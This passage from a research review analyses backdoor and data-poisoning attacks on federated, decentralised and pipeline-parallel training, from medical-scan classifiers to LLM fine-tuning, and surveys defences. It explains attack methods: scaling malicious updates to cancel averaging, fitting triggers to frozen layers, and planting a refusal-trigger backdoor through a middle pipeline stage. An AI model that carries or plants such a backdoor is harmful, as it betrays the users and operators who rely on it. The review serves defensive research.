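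The study used two networks pretrained on everyday photographs, MobileNetV2 with 2.2 million weights and VGG-16 with 134 million. Coduri fine-tuned each in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Classifier-only fine-tuning freezes the layers that extract features and trains only the last layers, which turn those features into a label. The table gives the results, in per cent, for centralised training with a tenth of the 5,712 training scans poisoned. The attack success rate covers only scans that show a tumour.

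| Network | Layers trained | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | All | 99.2 | 97.1 | 98.9 |
| VGG-16 | All | 98.0 | 80.2 | 99.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | Classifier only | 81.4 | 78.6 | 30.7 |
| VGG-16 | Classifier only | 94.5 | 89.2 | 9.3 |

The 18-point fall for VGG-16 would have revealed the attack. Coduri attributes the fall partly to a learning rate that was too high for that network.

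In the federated version, four clients held equal shares of the data and all took part in each of 20 rounds under FedAvg. The malicious clients only poisoned data and did not alter their updates. These are the attack success rates under full fine-tuning:

| Malicious clients | Poisoned share of each one's data | Poisoned share of all data | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7.5% | 33.8% | 58.7% |
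| 1 | 60% | 15% | 44.5% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 90% | 22.5% | 29.3% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 15% | 99.1% | 92.8% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 99.8% | 97.1% |

Coduri concludes that federated learning is more robust as long as most clients are honest, because a single malicious client never came close to the centralised result, even with more than twice as much poison. However, the federated runs also used lower learning rates (ten times lower for MobileNetV2 and a hundred times lower for VGG-16), trained for longer, and set aside a fifth of the data. In a separate centralised test, the attack had very high success rates at all of these learning rates, so the learning rate alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The study also appears to have run each federated configuration only once, which makes small differences unreliable. The dip at 90 per cent may be one of these, although Coduri suggests it occurs because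 such an extreme update conflicts with the honest ones.

The federated results allow a cleaner comparison. One client that poisoned 60 per cent of its data contributed 684 poisoned scans, and two clients that each poisoned 30 per cent contributed 685 in total. The training was otherwise identical, but the attack's success rate on VGG-16 was 44.5 per cent with one poisoned client and 99.1 per cent with two. When all four clients held poisoned scans, federated learning gave almost no protection. That could happen even if every hospital were honest, for instance if all four added scans from the same poisoned public collection.

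### How averaging dilutes one client's poison

A simplified example shows where the dilution comes from. Suppose 100 clients hold 1,000 examples each, one client's examples are all poisoned, and the server picks ten clients per round. The poison rate is then 1 per cent, and the malicious client's average weight in training is also 1 per cent, the same as if an operator had pooled the data. But the client has a weight of 10 per cent in about one round in ten, and no weight in the others.

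We rate the backdoor's strength from 0 (absent) to 1 (complete) and assume that a gradient step on only poisoned data closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. For now, we ignore that honest training weakens the backdoor.

In centralised training, one step on all the data raises the strength from 0 to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. In federated learning with one local step, the strength reaches 0.1 in the client's own copy and rises by 0.01 in the shared model when the server picks that client. The average gain over all rounds is also 0.001 per round.

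This equality no longer holds when the client takes more local steps. After 20 steps, the client's copy reaches 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88, so the shared model rises by 0.088 in that round and by 0.0088 per round on average. Twenty centralised steps would have added about 0.020. The client's later steps add little because its copy learns the backdoor quickly, while the centralised model has barely learned it and so still gets large gradients from the poisoned examples.

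Scaling reverses the advantage. If the client multiplies its update by ten, it cancels the server's averaging:

| Training | Gain when the poison takes part | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised, 1 step | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Federated, 1 local step | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Centralised, 20 steps | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Federated, 20 local steps | 0.088 | 0.0088 |
| Federated, 20 local steps, update scaled by 10 | 0.88 | 0.088 |

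In the centralised rows, a "round" means the stated number of steps. Someone who only supplies data has no equivalent of what the last row describes, and federated clients may lose it too if the server clips updates.

Honest training then weakens the backdoor. If each honest round removes 2 per cent of the backdoor's remaining strength, its strength falls from 0.88 to 0.72 after ten rounds, when the client can expect its next turn. If each round removes 20 per cent, it falls to 0.09.

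The same reasoning may explain the jump between one and two malicious hospitals. In the extreme case, every honest client wipes the backdoor from its own copy each round and every malicious client fully restores it. The backdoor's strength in the shared model then equals the malicious clients' weight, which is 0.25 with one malicious client in four and 0.5 with two. A network changes its answer once the trigger outweighs the other evidence in the picture, so doubling the backdoor's strength could raise the success rate from a third to nearly 100%.

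### Data heterogeneity

When honest clients' data differ, their updates partly cancel, so a malicious update has more effect. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, measured this with ten clients, one of them malicious. The attacker always held 1,000 pictures drawn evenly from the whole dataset, stamped with a small plus sign and mislabelled. Only the division of data among the honest clients changed, controlled by a parameter α. A lower α makes their mixtures of classes differ more. The table shows averages over five runs, in per cent.

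| α | Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 89.9 | 64.3 | 75.7 | 89.7 |
| 0.5 | 89.6 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 90.4 |
| 0.25 | 88.5 | 77.3 | 71.8 | 91.5 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the attack's success rate rose by 13 points, while clean accuracy fell by just over one point. On CIFAR-10, the attack was already so successful that it had little room to improve.

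Heterogeneity also made one defence more damaging to the model's accuracy. With RLR, the rule that can reverse a step when clients disagree, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 20 per cent at α = 1 and to 30 at α = 0.25, but the second figure varied too much between runs for the difference to mean much. Clean accuracy fell more clearly, from 74.1 per cent at α = 1 to 57.1 at α = 0.25. The gap between the model's best and worst class grew from 46 to 90 points, so the defended model was nearly useless on at least one class.

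The brain-scan study suggests the opposite. With one malicious client and uneven data, success rates under full fine-tuning were 18 to 19 per cent on VGG-16, compared with 29 to 44 per cent on even data. On MobileNetV2 they were 45 to 53 per cent, compared with 41 to 69 per cent. This may be partly because the uneven split gave the malicious client 21 per cent of the data instead of 25. The split also made that client's data lopsided, whereas Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu kept their attacker's data balanced. The effect of heterogeneity on backdoors may therefore depend on which clients have unusual data.

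For untargeted attacks the evidence is more consistent. Min-Sum reduced accuracy on MNIST much more with skewed data than with mixed data, and the theoretical error bounds grow with the differences between clients. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that when clients' data differ, many honest updates cluster away from the true mean, and most defences accept a false update placed in that cluster as honest.

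### The number of clients and the share sampled

Adding honest clients reduces the weight of a malicious one. In a simulation with 50 institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that bad records had a negligible effect even under the plain mean. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) found much greater damage with four hospitals. Their model turns MRI scans of the brain into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. They mixed random noise into one hospital's training scans at levels of 10, 50 or 100 per cent. Under FedAvg, high noise at that hospital made the shared model unusable, but the coordinate-wise median restored it almost fully in most cases. The median helped less reliably at low noise, and the researchers suggest that a little noise may resemble the natural differences between hospitals' scanners.

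The two studies also differ in task and in how bad the data were, so the number of institutions can't explain all of the difference in their results. Still, one institution in a group of four has more than ten times the weight of one in a group of 50.

The share of clients that the server samples can make little difference to the average gain. In the example with 100 clients, if the server picked all of them every round, the malicious client would have a weight of 1 per cent each time and the same average gain of 0.0088. This fits Cao and Gong's results with fake clients. Sampling matters more for attacks that need a large jump in one round or several malicious clients in the same round.

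### Local steps and the server's own step size

There is little direct evidence on local training. Coduri had clients make one pass through their data per round, and Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu had them make two. Dao and colleagues list the number of local passes among the settings that differ between published studies, which is one reason the studies' results are hard to compare. The effect of local steps in the worked example therefore comes from arithmetic, and these experiments did not test it.

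Dao and colleagues tested a related setting, the server's learning rate. The server multiplies the combined update by this number before adding it to the model, so a rate of 0.1 applies only a tenth of each round's change. With a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, a higher rate made the backdoor take hold faster and succeed more often, but also made it fade faster once the attack stopped. This happened because recent updates, whether poisoned or clean, counted for more. At 0.1 the backdoor grew slowly and lasted longer. The researchers recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6.

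An operator who can tell when an attack has ended might prefer a high rate, while one who fears a brief attack just before release would want a low rate, since the backdoor has less time to form.

### The timing of the attack

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors last longer when they are planted late in training. The BackFed tests all began after the model had converged, so they favour the attacker.

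The damage also depends on whether the attack is spread out or concentrated, and this can reverse the ranking of defences. In those tests on CIFAR-10, a fixed patch succeeded on 81 per cent of inputs under RFA when clients poisoned their data slowly, but on 23 per cent when they sent scaled updates in a single round. Krum stopped the slow attack but not the single-round one.

In centralised training an outsider rarely controls the timing, beyond choosing whether to target pretraining or fine-tuning data.

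### Frozen layers

In the brain-scan study, freezing the feature layers had a larger effect than switching between federated and centralised training. Ordinary triggers require the model to learn new features, which frozen layers can't do. In the federated tests on evenly divided data, one malicious client achieved attack success rates of 8 to 18 per cent on VGG-16 and 20 to 32 per cent on MobileNetV2. Even these figures may overstate the backdoor's effect, because a network with a clean accuracy of around 70 per cent will mistake some tumours for healthy tissue without any trigger.

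An attacker could force the classifier to learn the square by poisoning more scans, but this visibly damaged the model. In centralised training, a success rate above 80 per cent required poisoning 60 per cent of the scans, which reduced accuracy on clean scans to about 50 per cent.

This protection has a price. Without any attack, freezing cost MobileNetV2 almost 18 points of accuracy and VGG-16 three and a half. It also fails against an attacker who designs the trigger for the frozen layers. Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026), in *Let's focus*, studied systems in which a server trains the feature layers on public data and clients train only the classifier. Their attack has two steps:

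1. Use Grad-CAM, a tool that highlights the parts of a picture with the most influence on a network's output, to choose where the trigger goes.
2. Adjust the trigger's pixels until a picture that contains it produces nearly the same gradient as a genuine picture of the target class.

The trigger thus consists of features that the frozen layers already recognise. In tests on nine image and text datasets, three of them medical, it succeeded on about 80 per cent of inputs on average and 96.7 per cent at best. None of the six defences tested stopped it in every case. Coduri, by contrast, had used Grad-CAM to show that a backdoored network was relying on the white square.

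Training few weights is not the same as freezing features. LoRA's corrections change what the inner layers compute, and backdoors enter its adapters easily.

### Model size

Under full fine-tuning, the centralised backdoor succeeded about equally often on VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, although VGG-16 has 60 times as many weights. With one malicious client in a federation, the backdoor succeeded more often on MobileNetV2. That difference could come from the learning rate, which was ten times higher for MobileNetV2, or from the design of the networks.

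Results on language models conflict as well. In pretraining, as models got larger, one backdoor grew stronger, a brand preference grew weaker, and the number of documents needed for a simple backdoor hardly changed. Dao and colleagues studied only models with fewer than 20 million weights because clients often have limited hardware. Their results are therefore a poor guide to federated fine-tuning of models with billions of weights.

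### Federations without a server

Some federations have no server at all. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe the usual procedure. Each client trains its own model, sends it to a few neighbours, and mixes the models it receives into its own:

wᵢ ← αwᵢ + (1 − α) · (combination of the neighbours' models)

Here α sets how much client i relies on its own model. Every client ends up with a different final model. An attacker no longer has a central server to break into, but can send a different false model to each neighbour.

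The number of neighbours now matters more than the size of the network. A client that averages its own model equally with those of three neighbours gives each model a weight of 25 per cent, whether the network has 16 members or 16,000. Some honest clients may have several malicious neighbours and others none. No one sees all the models, so a client can't compare a suspicious one with the whole population. Fang and colleagues tried defences designed for servers in this setting and got unsatisfactory results. In their own method, BALANCE, each client accepts only models that are close to its own.

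Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured how a backdoor spreads through such a network. Sixteen participants fine-tuned a shared language model with LoRA, and one of them planted a trigger word that made the model refuse any request containing it. Honest participants absorbed part of the backdoor through averaging and passed it on in the next round. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the backdoor had little effect for the first twelve rounds, then spread quickly. By the end, the worst-affected honest participant's model refused up to 78 per cent of triggered requests, compared with 5 per cent without an attacker. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the average refusal rate among the attacker's direct neighbours ranged from 48 to 63 per cent.

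The attacker was one of 16 participants, or 6 per cent of the network, a smaller share than the one client in four whose attack on brain scans only partly succeeded. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and this attacker ignored the models it received, so honest training never weakened the backdoor in its own model. But it shows that a small share of the participants doesn't guarantee a small effect.

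The researchers' defence, CHORUS, lets each participant's neighbours test its adapter together. In the first test, they show the adapter an example of a refusal, count how often it copies it, and then vote. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal far more readily. In the second, they collect refusal sentences from the adapter and check whether showing it one of them makes it more likely to produce that sentence. The example changes little if the adapter has already memorised the sentence. In the main experiment, the tests missed 10 and 8 per cent of the malicious adapters when used alone and none when used together. The attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell to at most 2.2 per cent, and the defence rejected no more than 4.7 per cent of honest adapters. CHORUS requires an honest majority in every neighbourhood, and both tests look for refusals, so a backdoor with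 a different effect would need different tests.

### Models trained by strangers over the internet

A model with billions of weights may not fit on a volunteer's computer. Projects that train such models over the internet can use pipeline parallelism, which gives each worker a few of the model's layers. The worker receives the output of the previous layers, runs it through its own and passes the result on. Gradients pass back through the workers in reverse order.

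In this arrangement, one party can control the data, as in centralised training, while strangers do the computing. The words "centralised" and "federated" usually describe both who controls the data and who does the computing.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a robust mean can't check what passes between pipeline stages. Federated clients send updates that a server can compare before combining them, but a pipeline worker sends its output straight to the next worker. A small error can then grow through later layers, and honest workers further down may appear to be at fault.

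Researchers at the company Pluralis Research place trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the numbers that pass through it and flags a worker whose output is too far from that average. It then signals later verifiers to ignore that batch, so they don't flag honest workers. A worker is removed after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one, and 100 steps without a violation cancel an earlier one.

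In tests with models of up to 4 billion weights and up to 176 workers, the design kept training on course. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious workers it caught with the share of its accusations that were correct, stayed above 90 per cent. Strong attacks were easier to catch than weak ones. The design assumes honest workers at the first and last stages, a majority of honest workers at every other stage, and an initial period with no attackers. It therefore still needs much of the trust that a single operator would normally provide, but places it in the verifiers and the workers at the first and last stages.

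These tests covered attacks that disrupt training, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) did this while controlling only a middle stage and none of the data. The backdoor still succeeded in 60 per cent of cases after safety training.

### Effects by factor

| Factor | Byzantine client | Gradient manipulation | Backdoor | Fine-tuning attack | Evidence |
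|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More heterogeneous data | False updates are harder to spot | Larger changes pass as honest | Stronger in one study, mostly weaker in another | Harmful updates stand out less | Good for untargeted attacks, mixed for backdoors |
| More honest clients | No protection under a plain mean; helps robust rules | Dilutes changes of ordinary size | Dilutes unscaled attacks | Probably dilutes them; shares below a fifth hardly tested | Moderate |
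| Smaller share sampled | Fewer but heavier appearances | Same average effect | Hinders attacks that need several clients at once | Not tested separately | Moderate |
| More local steps | Irrelevant, since the client can send anything | More change per round from data alone | More per round, but less than equal centralised training | Probably as for backdoors | Arithmetic only |
| Later attack | Less time to repair the model | Honest gradients correct it less | Lasts longer | Little later training to undo it | Good for backdoors in small models |
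| Frozen feature layers | Confines the damage to the trainable layers | Same | Stops ordinary triggers, not fitted ones | LoRA gives no such protection | Moderate, mostly from images |
| Larger model | No protection under a plain mean | Unclear | Conflicting results | No clear trend | Weak |
| No central server | Each client sees only its neighbours | Pipeline workers can alter values between stages | Honest clients pass it on | One participant in 16 can affect most of the others | Recent and thin |
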